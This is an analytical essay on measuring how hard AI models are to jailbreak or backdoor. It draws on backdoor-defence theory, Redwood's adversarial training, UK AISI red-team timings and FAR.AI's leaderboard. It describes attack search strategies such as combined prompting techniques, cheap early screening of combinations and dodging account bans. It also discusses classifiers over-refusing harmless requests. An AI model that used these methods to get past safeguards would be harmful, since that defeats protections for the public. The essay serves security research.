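The repairs help only against outsiders. Drawing the policy at random doesn't protect against a trainer who controls the draw. An explicit reduction can prove that anyone who triggers the backdoor can forge signatures, but the trainer has the signing key and doesn't need to forge them. Counting preparation as part of the attacker's work doesn't stop her either, because she made the failing inputs herself by generating a key, without any search. The attacker model has to include what she knows, as it would for someone who had been told the toy policy's code.

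In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model planted failures as a game. The attacker first chooses a yes-or-no function f from some class, and a distribution over inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. After seeing it, the attacker picks a second function f* from the same class, which must give the opposite answer on the trigger and agree with f on almost all other inputs. The defender receives a function and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger, so he doesn't have to search for the trigger himself.

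The random trigger serves the same purpose as the key in a hash function. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input about which the function's other answers reveal nothing, and the defender would have no reason to suspect it. Because the trigger is random, the defender has a general strategy. He draws fresh inputs from the distribution, labels them with the function he received, and trains a new function on them. The trigger is very unlikely to be among them, so the new function will probably give the original answer on it, and the defender can detect the backdoor because the two functions disagree there.

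Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defence works if f* differs from f on a share of inputs well below one over that dimension. A defender with limited computing power can defend any class that he can learn efficiently, but he can't defend the class of all programs of moderate size, under standard assumptions about obfuscation. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that its text reveals nothing useful about how it works. Classes such as small decision trees fall between these cases, and defending them is strictly easier than learning them.

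Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so the negative result is a reason to worry about them. But it assumes an attacker who can write any program, and ordinary training may be unable to produce a well-obfuscated one. The game also suggests a way to handle attackers who already know a failing input. If a defender can recognize such inputs as they arrive, the policy can refuse them, and it matters less that some people can find them without effort.

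### After someone publishes

The computation needed to find a failing input depends on what people already know, so publishing one can reduce it. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first SHA-1 collision, which took about 2⁶³ (nine quintillion) evaluations to find. Anyone can now download the two files. Because SHA-1 reads a message block by block, adding the same ending to both files produces a new collision without any further search.

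The same happens to policies. The first attacker may spend years guessing the toy policy's bad code, but each reader of her blog post needs to send only one message. Suppose that ten testers work full-time for a year, about 20,800 hours in all, to find one prompt that makes a chatbot fail. If 100,000 people then use the prompt, the search took about 12 minutes per person, and the later users did none of that work themselves.

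The damage depends on whether the finder publishes a single failing input or a way to make more. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, if a planted backdoor uses a suitable signature scheme, seeing many triggers does not help an outsider make a new one. A published trigger therefore gives readers only that trigger, which the developer can block, whereas the signing key would let them make as many as they like. When there is no planted backdoor, a prompting method that works for many requests is closer to the key, because each reader can use it to write prompts that no blocklist contains.

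The developer can also train a new policy, and an attacker may need a new search to break it. But anyone who has already downloaded the old weights still has the old policy, and the published input still works on it.

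## What counts as bad behaviour

An attacker wins only if the badness test B counts the policy's reply as bad, no matter who supplies the input. Whoever writes B makes choices that can change a policy's search cost by many orders of magnitude.

### Widening the test

Let B and B′ be two badness tests, and suppose that B′ flags every reply that B flags and perhaps some others. For instance, B might flag only help with serious crimes, while B′ flags insults as well. On any input x, the policy's failure probability under B′ is then at least its failure probability under B:

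f_B(x) ≤ f_B′(x)

When the test for bad behaviour is widened from B to B′, any input x with f_B(x) above the threshold δ also has f_B′(x) above δ, so every failing input under B is also a failing input under B′. An attacker's program that finds a failing input under B therefore also finds one under B′, at the same cost. Widening the test can lower the search cost but cannot raise it, so a policy that is (t, ε)-secure under B′ is also (t, ε)-secure under B.

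The toy policy does something harmful on one code in 2⁴⁰. Suppose that it also gets the date wrong on about one code in 1,000. If only the harmful act counts as a failure, the policy has 40 bits of security against someone who can only send messages. If wrong dates count too, it has about 10. The developer could add 30 bits without changing the policy, just by no longer counting wrong dates as failures, so a security figure is meaningful only when the test for bad behaviour is given with it.

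The proof doesn't rank tests that only partly overlap. If one test flags insults and another flags wrong dates, one policy can be more secure than another under the first test and less secure under the second.

Lowering the threshold δ, like widening the test for bad behaviour, can only add to the inputs that count as failures, because any input that fails more than half the time also fails more than one time in 100. For a policy that answers at random, the choice of δ can matter as much as the choice of which behaviours count as bad. Suppose an attacker has to try ten wordings to find one that gets a harmful reply 2% of the time, and a million to find one that gets it 60% of the time. The search covers ten wordings if δ is 1/100 and a million if δ is 1/2. If she needs only one harmful reply, she can send the 2% wording 35 times for an even chance of getting it, so the higher threshold greatly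 overstates her difficulty. If she needs a long run of harmful replies, the lower threshold understates it. FAR.AI's leaderboard, introduced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices what it takes to "reliably jailbreak" a model (to get past its safeguards by prompting), and "reliably" sets a threshold of this sort.

A low threshold also requires an accurate test. If δ is 1/100 and an automatic judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies on every input, then every input counts as failing and the policy has no measured security.

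### A policy that always refuses

A policy that answers every message with "I can't help with that" never gives a harmful reply. If only harmful replies count as failures, the policy is perfectly secure, and even the hard-coded attacker can't break it, because no failing input exists. But if refusing a reasonable request also counts, any such request breaks it. Christiano's phrase "fails to do even roughly what we want" covers this case, since a person who asks for a translation and gets a refusal has not received even roughly what she wanted.

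Developers deliberately let deployed models refuse some harmless requests. Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic said in July 2026 that they also block many requests it would prefer to allow, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin makes failures easier to find if wrongful refusals count as failures, but it can't reduce security if only harmful replies count. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) describes a wrongful refusal that its author ran into by accident when he asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and a classifier moved him to an older model.

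A developer can also leave refusals out of the test and measure usefulness separately. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model has to tell pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. The model may abstain on any picture an attacker submits, but it can enter only if it correctly labels 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Villa and colleagues' completeness requirement serves the same purpose for language models.

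Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, gives each learning algorithm two scores. The first is the probability of a catastrophe, which he defines as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. The second is the total reward the system earns if no catastrophe happens. A policy that always refuses does perfectly on the first score and presumably badly on the second. Separate scores are better here than a single wide test, which would count a needless refusal and a poisoning as the same event.

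Refusing is not always safe. A self-driving car that stops dead on a motorway, unlike an image classifier that abstains, has made a dangerous decision. Christiano assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens in the world. A commenter on his post called this a strong assumption because, if the judge looked only at outcomes, disaster would be unavoidable in some possible worlds. Christiano's judge sees the agent's actions as well as its observations, and flags an episode only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision. A car crushed by a falling tree hasn't failed on this definition, but somebody has to work out what information the car could have had about the tree.

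### Judges who must agree

Much of the research on fooling image classifiers allows only small changes to a picture whose correct label is already known. Brown and colleagues let attackers submit any picture, so people have to judge what each one shows. An attack succeeds only if every human judge agrees that the picture is unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle, and the model confidently gives the other label. A picture that is half bird and half bicycle doesn't count, because it has no correct label.

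If a failure counts only when every judge agrees, adding a judge can only remove failures from the count, so it can only increase the measured search effort. Suppose five judges each mistake a clear picture for an unclear one 5% of the time, independently. About 23% of the real failures then don't count, and an attacker has to find 1.3 real failures on average for each one that does. This distortion is small for pictures of birds and bicycles, but it would be large for harms on which experts often disagree.

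The contest's stated goal is the strictest standard, a model that makes no confident mistakes. Brown and colleagues don't settle for models whose mistakes are just hard to find, so they give attackers full access to each model. But their large prize goes to the first model that survives 90 days of attacks. Survival is evidence about what the contestants could find in that time, so in practice the prize rewards models whose mistakes are hard to find.

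Christiano, one of Brown's co-authors, had put a similar limit on inputs in *Learning with catastrophes*. An episode counts as a catastrophe only if the agent's observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle them. For a self-driving car, this would exclude sensor readings that no road could produce. This limit is less useful for a chatbot, because an attacker can type anything, so any text is an input the chatbot could really receive.

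It is often unclear whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and two of them are "dual use", meaning they help both attackers and defenders. Companies hire professionals to break into their systems and report what they find, and their work involves much of what a criminal would do. Anthropic says the difference is who does the work and under what authorization.

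The test B(x, y) takes only the message and the reply as input, so it must return the same verdict for the professional and the criminal. A better test would need a third argument for the circumstances, which an attacker would try to fake. Anthropic expects to block the riskier dual-use requests until it can limit access to people it has reason to trust. Brown's rule would exclude many of these requests as ambiguous, so a model that helped every criminal who sent one would still look secure.

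### Bad intentions and bad work

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano distinguishes policies that act against the user's intent, which worry him, from policies that try to help but do it badly. So he could accept a system that recommends a dictionary because it can't translate French. Counting only failures of intent narrows the test, so the same policy gets a higher security figure.

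He later told Dai that by an aligned system he meant one that helps him achieve his goals as well as it can, with no fixed level of helpfulness required. He added that even this was not exactly right and that he had no simple definition.

A tester can't apply this test by looking only at a message and its reply. Suppose two policies tell a patient to take the same wrong dose, one out of ignorance and the other to hurt him. To tell them apart, the tester would need to find out what each policy can do at its best, for example by asking the same question as part of a pharmacy exam. If a policy gets the dose right in the exam and wrong for the patient, it wasn't ignorant. But then the test depends on the policy's behaviour across many inputs, not just the one the attacker named.

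Dai pointed out that a system may misread requests without noticing, which raises the question of how much its good intentions are worth. A commenter on Dai's post added that a system meant to check with its user before doing anything drastic first has to recognize that an action is drastic. An assistant that deletes a company's customer records because somebody asked it to "clear out the old accounts" may have meant well. Christiano thought Dai's argument reasonable but not decisive, and Dai later noted that he had been using "corrigibility" in a slightly different sense.

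Dai's position seems stronger for measuring security. An attacker who finds a request that a well-meaning policy reliably misreads can do as much damage as one who turns the policy against its user. The same applies to Christiano's search through billions of plans, because a model that misunderstands a plan will rate it just as wrongly as a malicious one.

### Failures that no judge recognizes

In his 2016 exchange with Christiano, Dai argued that a scheme that trains a red team needs a human judge because "security breach" is an intuitive idea that nobody can fully formalize. But people will fail to recognize some catastrophic failures, and sufficiently capable AI systems will eventually trigger those failures. A red team trained on the judge's verdicts will also learn them imperfectly, so it will miss some failures the judge would have caught.

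Christiano had already accepted the main point five months before his post on security amplification. *Learning with catastrophes* allows a human judge only for weak AI systems, since a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive. For powerful systems, he wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training and has some way of understanding what that system is doing. Amplification might produce such a team, but the team is also a policy and may itself fail on some inputs.

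The training procedure in the same post makes the judge's blind spots more serious. An agent plays a game against an adversary that controls its surroundings and wins if the judge calls the result catastrophic. The adversary gets a reward of +1 for each win and −1 for each loss, and the agent trains on the episodes it lost with a reward of −1. Before each real episode, they repeat the game until the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. If the judge misses a catastrophe, the agent gets no training signal from it and the adversary gets −1, so training steers the adversary away from the failures that the judge misses.

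If the judge misses some catastrophes but raises no false alarms, the measured search cost is at least as high as the true search cost, and possibly far higher.

The Alignment Research Center sets this problem aside in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. It uses a catastrophe detector C as its badness test and assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching all catastrophes but would take too many resources to run on every output after training. Without the second assumption, a developer could run C on every reply and replace each flagged reply with a refusal. The policy would then be perfectly secure as measured by C, leaving little to estimate, and the remaining danger would lie in the replies that C wrongly passes. The same applies to any badness test that is practical to run during use, so a good score on such a test may be weak evidence about harm.

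### When being persuaded is a failure

Judges can also be uncertain in principle, as with Christiano's example of a wrong but very convincing argument. In the extreme case, such arguments could make people believe almost anything. But good arguments also change people's minds, so changing someone's mind can't in itself count as a failure.

Under Christiano's proposed criterion, a person's evaluation of an argument went wrong if, on fully understanding how the evaluation worked, they would not think that they should have been persuaded. This is because, if someone told them in advance that they would hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, they would accept X at once. The criterion works well for crude tricks. A voter who learns that he changed his mind because of the music in an advertisement will probably disown the change. The criterion doesn't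 settle whether an argument is wrong if it still convinces a person at every level of reflection, and Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument like that.

Christiano gives a related example involving a gut reaction. Someone considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture may panic and answer irrationally, and may be unable to break the reaction into steps they could check. Christiano suggests asking the question again with many details changed, and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. If the person still gives the same answer after this, he doubts there are clear grounds for calling it a vulnerability.

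We can detect some tricks without a theory of good reasoning. If the same source can convince a judge of X on one day and of the opposite on another, with no relevant new facts in between, then the judge was wrongly convinced at least once. This test catches the extreme case of an attacker who can convince the judge of any position, but not a source that always argues for the same wrong conclusion.

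When arguments pass every check and still worry us, a tester can compute the search cost twice, once counting persuasion by such arguments as a failure and once not. By the proof about wider tests, the cost under any intermediate view lies between the two figures.

### A baseline that moves

Developers have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, even without a definition of good reasoning. Anthropic's July 2026 post therefore included an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it worked on with industry partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

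Each jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools she already has. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds experts up. Output that mixes good answers with bad ones scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
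- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily she can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it because one output was severe enough on its own, or because nobody can fix the problem soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

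Christiano's definition separates how bad a reply is from how much work it takes to obtain, while this scale adds the two together. Two of its axes, capability gain and breadth, describe the harm. The other two mostly describe the attacker's effort, which itself has several dimensions.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been severe at that time, assuming no other tool could have found it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same model behaviour provides no capability gain and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

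Under this rule, fewer replies count as harmful as public tools improve, so finding a failure in an unchanged policy takes as much effort as before, or more. This is sensible if the purpose is to measure the harm that a model adds, since refusing to find a flaw that every scanner finds protects nobody. But a rise in the figure from one year to the next doesn't show that a developer's safeguards have improved. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the skill, time or money that a harmful task needs, so a reply can still count as harmful when a difficult public method exists.

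The rule would also have helped Anthropic in a dispute over export controls. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government put the controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers allegedly got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic tested less capable models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that many of them could do the same. On Anthropic's scale, the researchers' alleged result would therefore score low on capability gain, perhaps zero. Anthropic may well be right, but it also drafted the scale. Resilient Cyber expects people to doubt the credibility of a framework that belongs to the companies it rates, and would prefer an independent standards body to run it. It also objects that the four axes ignore where the model is running, since a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is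 an emergency in a system that can change a company's servers by itself.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released an industry-wide framework with four factors that closely match those in Anthropic's draft, Kumari reports in *Explained*. Each factor is scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the framework strikingly similar to the draft, with the same moving baseline. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic, for instance, scores zero for capability gain if an attacker can buy an equally good attack on the black market. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. It is collecting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

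### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

The Forum gives its top score for capability gain to a jailbreak that leaves the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, so it may comply with a harmful request but answer it poorly. A test that counts every non-refusal as a failure treats such an answer as a full success for the attacker.

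It is hard to measure how good a harmful answer is. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and an AI judge may not have the expertise either. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the fraction of the original model's accuracy that is lost:

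tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on replies that are not refusals. If a model originally gets 90% of the questions right, and gets right 45% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among attacks that got past the refusals about equally often. The attack with the lowest tax matters most. If it barely reduces accuracy, then making a model refuse a topic leaves its ability nearly intact, and an attacker who uses that attack can recover that ability.

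Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. This is partly because weaker models often failed to understand requests disguised by elaborate jailbreaks. The strongest automated attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On the three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, it also got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifier. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

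The evidence comes from one company's models and from multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous work. On two of the five question sets, the relative loss did not fall steadily as models improved. Still, the result is more believable because a company has little to gain from reporting that jailbreaks of its best model work well.

A test that counts only competent harmful answers is narrower than one that counts every non-refusal, so it gives an equal or higher search cost. The two costs could be far apart if the tax is 92%, but they would be nearly the same if it is 2%, and a developer could then count every non-refusal without much error.

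Long tasks are an exception, because small losses compound. Suppose a harmful project takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and an unprotected model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the project 60% of the time. If a jailbreak removes 7.7% of the model's accuracy on each step, the completion rate falls to 27%, and if it removes 33.1%, to about 1%. Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in their data. The relative loss was nearly twice as large on questions that need a lot of reasoning as on questions that mostly need recall. In a preliminary experiment in which Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task, not just answer questions, the average loss was 40%.

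## What measured attack costs show

Once testers decide which replies count as bad, they can measure a policy's search cost by attacking it and recording what they spend. Research groups have done this since 2022, counting contractors' minutes, experts' hours and dollars of computing. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the search cost, while an unsuccessful one gives a lower limit that holds only for the kind of search the testers used.

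### Contractors looking for injuries

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an experiment that Christiano had proposed (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). The experiment used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and any sentence in which a character was injured counted as a catastrophic failure. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system threw out sentences that scored too high. An attacker succeeded by writing a passage in which someone was injured but which the classifier scored as safe.

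The classifier was first trained on about 166,000 labelled passages, then went through three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors wrote passages that fooled the classifier, another model paraphrased them, and contractors then rewrote further passages with a tool that suggested changes. The three rounds produced about 19,000 training passages.

Ziegler and colleagues measured the search cost as the time contractors spent attacking divided by the number of failures they found. Working by hand, contractors needed 20 minutes per failure against the original classifier and 44 against the hardened one. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes, respectively. The estimates are fairly precise because contractors found many failures. For attacks by hand, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the hardened classifier's time to the original's is 1.5 to 3.5.

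Ordinary testing would not have shown this improvement. On 100,033 passages that nobody had written to fool the classifier, 2,447 of them injurious, the original and hardened versions each let two injurious passages through. The hardened classifier was about twice as secure by Christiano's standard, even though its failure rate was no lower.

Doubling the attacker's work adds one bit of security. Christiano hoped that every round of amplification would double that work. Three rounds of adversarial training, a different method, doubled it once in total. The published attack times may understate the security of the finished system, because contractors could submit a passage as soon as its score fell below 0.05, while the finished system rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.002, which would have been harder to get past.

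They may also overstate it, because contractors were not the best attackers available. The injuries they found in the hardened classifier were often borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had already died. When the researchers attacked the same classifiers with the same tool, they found passages with direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. This is what Dai had predicted about red teams. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had made some gains against the attacks it trained on, but he thought it had probably made little progress against some others.

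### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

Later measurements have focused on the safeguards of commercial chatbots. Testers usually record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to comply with most harmful requests in a domain.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. The institute puts this at about a 40-fold increase, or a little over five bits, far more than Redwood achieved.

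Some of that difference comes from work that was already published. The expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness, so the ten minutes include finding and applying it but not the original work of discovering it. The later system required a new technique. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

Seven hours is also a rough estimate of the average, because it comes from one successful search. If success were equally likely in every hour of work, a single search that took seven hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere between about two hours and 280. Redwood's contractors could be timed more precisely only because they repeated the search so often. (Experts learn as they go, so success is probably not equally likely in every hour, but the interval would still be wide.)

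The time needed to break a system varies almost as much between topics as between systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He found models with downloadable weights 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

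The British lab's team is still getting past chatbots' safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, it took about six hours in 2026 to coax hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team also used its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, and a count of expert hours leaves these out. An attacker with the same skill but no such program would need longer.

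Developers often publish the total time that all their testers spent. Anthropic put "thousands of hours of red teaming" in the title of its 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations with its models in real time. These totals can't be compared directly with the institute's seven hours, because they include the time of testers who found nothing.

The total time testers spend can still give a lower limit on the cost of an attack, even if none of them succeeds. Suppose testers spend a total of 3,000 hours on a system and none finds a universal jailbreak. If success is equally likely in every hour, we can be 95% confident that testers like these would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find one. But the 3,000 hours could come from ten experts working 300 hours each or 300 volunteers working ten hours each. If one person must spend 20 hours learning how the system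 responds before finding a jailbreak, no number of volunteers working ten hours each would find one.

### The 1,500 attacks of the AI Security Leaderboard

The most systematic attempt to measure the cost of search is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., July 2026). It tested four leading models in the same way: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

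Timm and colleagues collected 67 prompting techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. People who jailbreak models usually combine several techniques, and these 67 allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more that he or she judged likely to work.

The test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each domain had 72 requests. Half stated a plainly harmful aim, and half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages, and a combination had to pass each one separately for every model and domain:

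1. In the first stage, it had to work on at least four of eight requests.
2. In the second, it had to work on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. In the third, it had to work on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests, or 75%. If it did, it counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
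|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's choices succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 (77% versus 6.3%) and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro (46% versus 1.8%). These ratios are measured values of M, the attacker's advantage over blind search, and they fall at the low end of Christiano's guess of ten to a thousand for attacks on people. The expert seems to have found the same weaknesses as random search, but more efficiently, since both did best in the same domains.

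Another model judged the replies. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 replies and found that the automatic judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The measured search cost is therefore higher than it would be if people judged the replies.

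The judge's errors matter most for biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any model, not even on Grok or Gemini. The judge missed 33% of the real successes there, so a combination that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually fail the final stage. The expert's combinations did pass that stage ten times on the older Grok 4.3, but the zeros in biology are still weaker evidence of good defences than they appear. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't change the comparison between models, which is probably right when the counts are as far apart as 63 and zero.

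### Turning a search into a price

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what Timm and colleagues spent on random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would stop searching once she found it, then use extra queries to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what this attacker would pay.

She goes through the combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If fewer than four succeed, she drops it. Otherwise she tests it on 103 requests in all and stops if it succeeds on at least 75% of them. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation. It is the smallest sample that can distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the lower rate and an 80% chance of recognizing the higher one. Her expected cost is

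cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R

Here c is the average price of a query and s is the average chance that a combination passes the first eight requests. The bracket is therefore the average number of queries used on each combination. The pool holds n combinations, and she should expect W of them to pass both tests, so she has to go through roughly n/W. R corrects for successes that resemble each other.

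Suppose that a query costs five cents, one combination in ten passes the first test, and 20 out of 1,000 should pass both. She then uses an average of 17.5 queries per combination and tries about 50 combinations, for a total of 875 queries, or about $44 if R is 1. Without the first test, she would use 103 queries on every combination and pay about $258.

For Grok 4.5, the formula gives costs from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, excluding biology. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gives $307 to $581. An attacker who skips the first test would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini, so running that test makes the search several times cheaper.

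The cost also depends on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, where the formula gives $206. Both figures come from the same experiment, but the lower one is the average spending per jailbreak found, while the higher one also accounts for the cost of establishing reliability and for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings and found that the dollar amounts changed but the models' ranking did not.

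The correction R deserves some doubt. Timm and colleagues measure how many techniques each pair of successful combinations shares. If ten successful combinations all use the same idea, R is 10, and the formula treats the search as though only one jailbreak existed. But if ten of 1,000 combinations work, an attacker who tries them at random will find one after about 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how hard the model is to repair, since a developer who blocks the shared idea would stop all ten at once.

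### When nobody finds a jailbreak

With no successes, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Timm and colleagues replace it with a lower limit. Suppose that each random combination has a chance p of being a universal jailbreak. The chance that 1,000 independent tries all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If each combination an attacker tries has probability p of working, the chance that 1,000 in a row fail is about 5% when p is 0.3%, and lower when p is higher. So after 1,000 failures and no successes, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n failures and no successes is close to 3/n. An attacker with a 0.3% success rate would try about 334 combinations on average to find one that worked. Timm and colleagues estimate that this search would cost about $14,200, and they give that figure as the minimum cost of a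 universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The limit applies to the average cost, though they describe it as what an attacker "will have to spend". An attacker with a hit rate of 0.3% has a 25% chance of success within 96 tries, so a quarter of such attackers would pay less than a third of the average. In terms of (t, ε)-security, a developer can't establish from 1,000 failed tries that ε is as low as one in a million, because a single try could still succeed with a probability of up to 0.3%.

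The pool contains more than 100 million valid combinations, so at a hit rate just under 0.3%, up to 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks without making the result surprising. The 0.3% limit also applies only to an attacker who draws at random from the same pool. A person can choose much better than that, as the expert's hit rates on Grok and Gemini show. The expert's 500 combinations also failed on the two strongest models, but one person chose them deliberately instead of sampling at random, so the rule of three gives no limit for other experts.

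The $14,200 figure looks too high for a careful attacker, who drops failing combinations early. Testing 334 combinations takes about 2,700 queries if each fails the first test, and about 34,000 if each gets the full 103. The figure works out to more than $5 a query in the first case and 41 cents in the second, which suggests that it describes an attacker who tests everything in full. Yet Timm and colleagues give the same figure for both kinds of attacker, and for every model and domain in which they found nothing, although the models' prices differ. If 41 cents a query is right, an attacker who drops failures early could test all 334 combinations for about $1,100.

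### Costs outside the formula

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes her approach according to how the model responds, because repeatedly querying the live model would have been too expensive across so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop working. Leaving them out therefore probably makes the two models that came out best look more robust than they are.

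Attackers who adapt have repeatedly broken defences that rated strong in earlier tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The time needed to break the strongest models is a better guide to their security than the price of a random search. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. He said his team had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading model with downloadable weights.

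An expert can be cheaper than a random search. At an assumed $200 an hour, the six hours that the British team needed for OpenAI's chatbot would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,200. This is only an illustration, because the two figures may concern different models and don't use the same standard of success, but it shows why a lower limit on the cost of one method is a poor guide to the cost of the cheapest method.

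The formula counts only the cost of queries, leaving out the cost of the 67 techniques, the program that combines them and the automatic judge. An attacker who has to build these first will pay far more for her first jailbreak than for later ones. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the figures are useful for comparing how hard models are to break, but are not actual prices. Bernstein and Lange found the same problem with tables computed in advance, although an attacker can copy techniques from a public forum more easily than she can copy 2⁸⁶ points.

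Developers can also raise the cost of an attack by monitoring accounts. Gleave considers account bans weak at present because resellers sell new accounts cheaply, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If a provider closed an account after 50 harmful queries and required a $20 deposit for each new one, the 2,700 queries in the example above would take 54 accounts and add about $1,100 to the attack's cost. The policy would not change, as with the limit on tries per second in the toy example.

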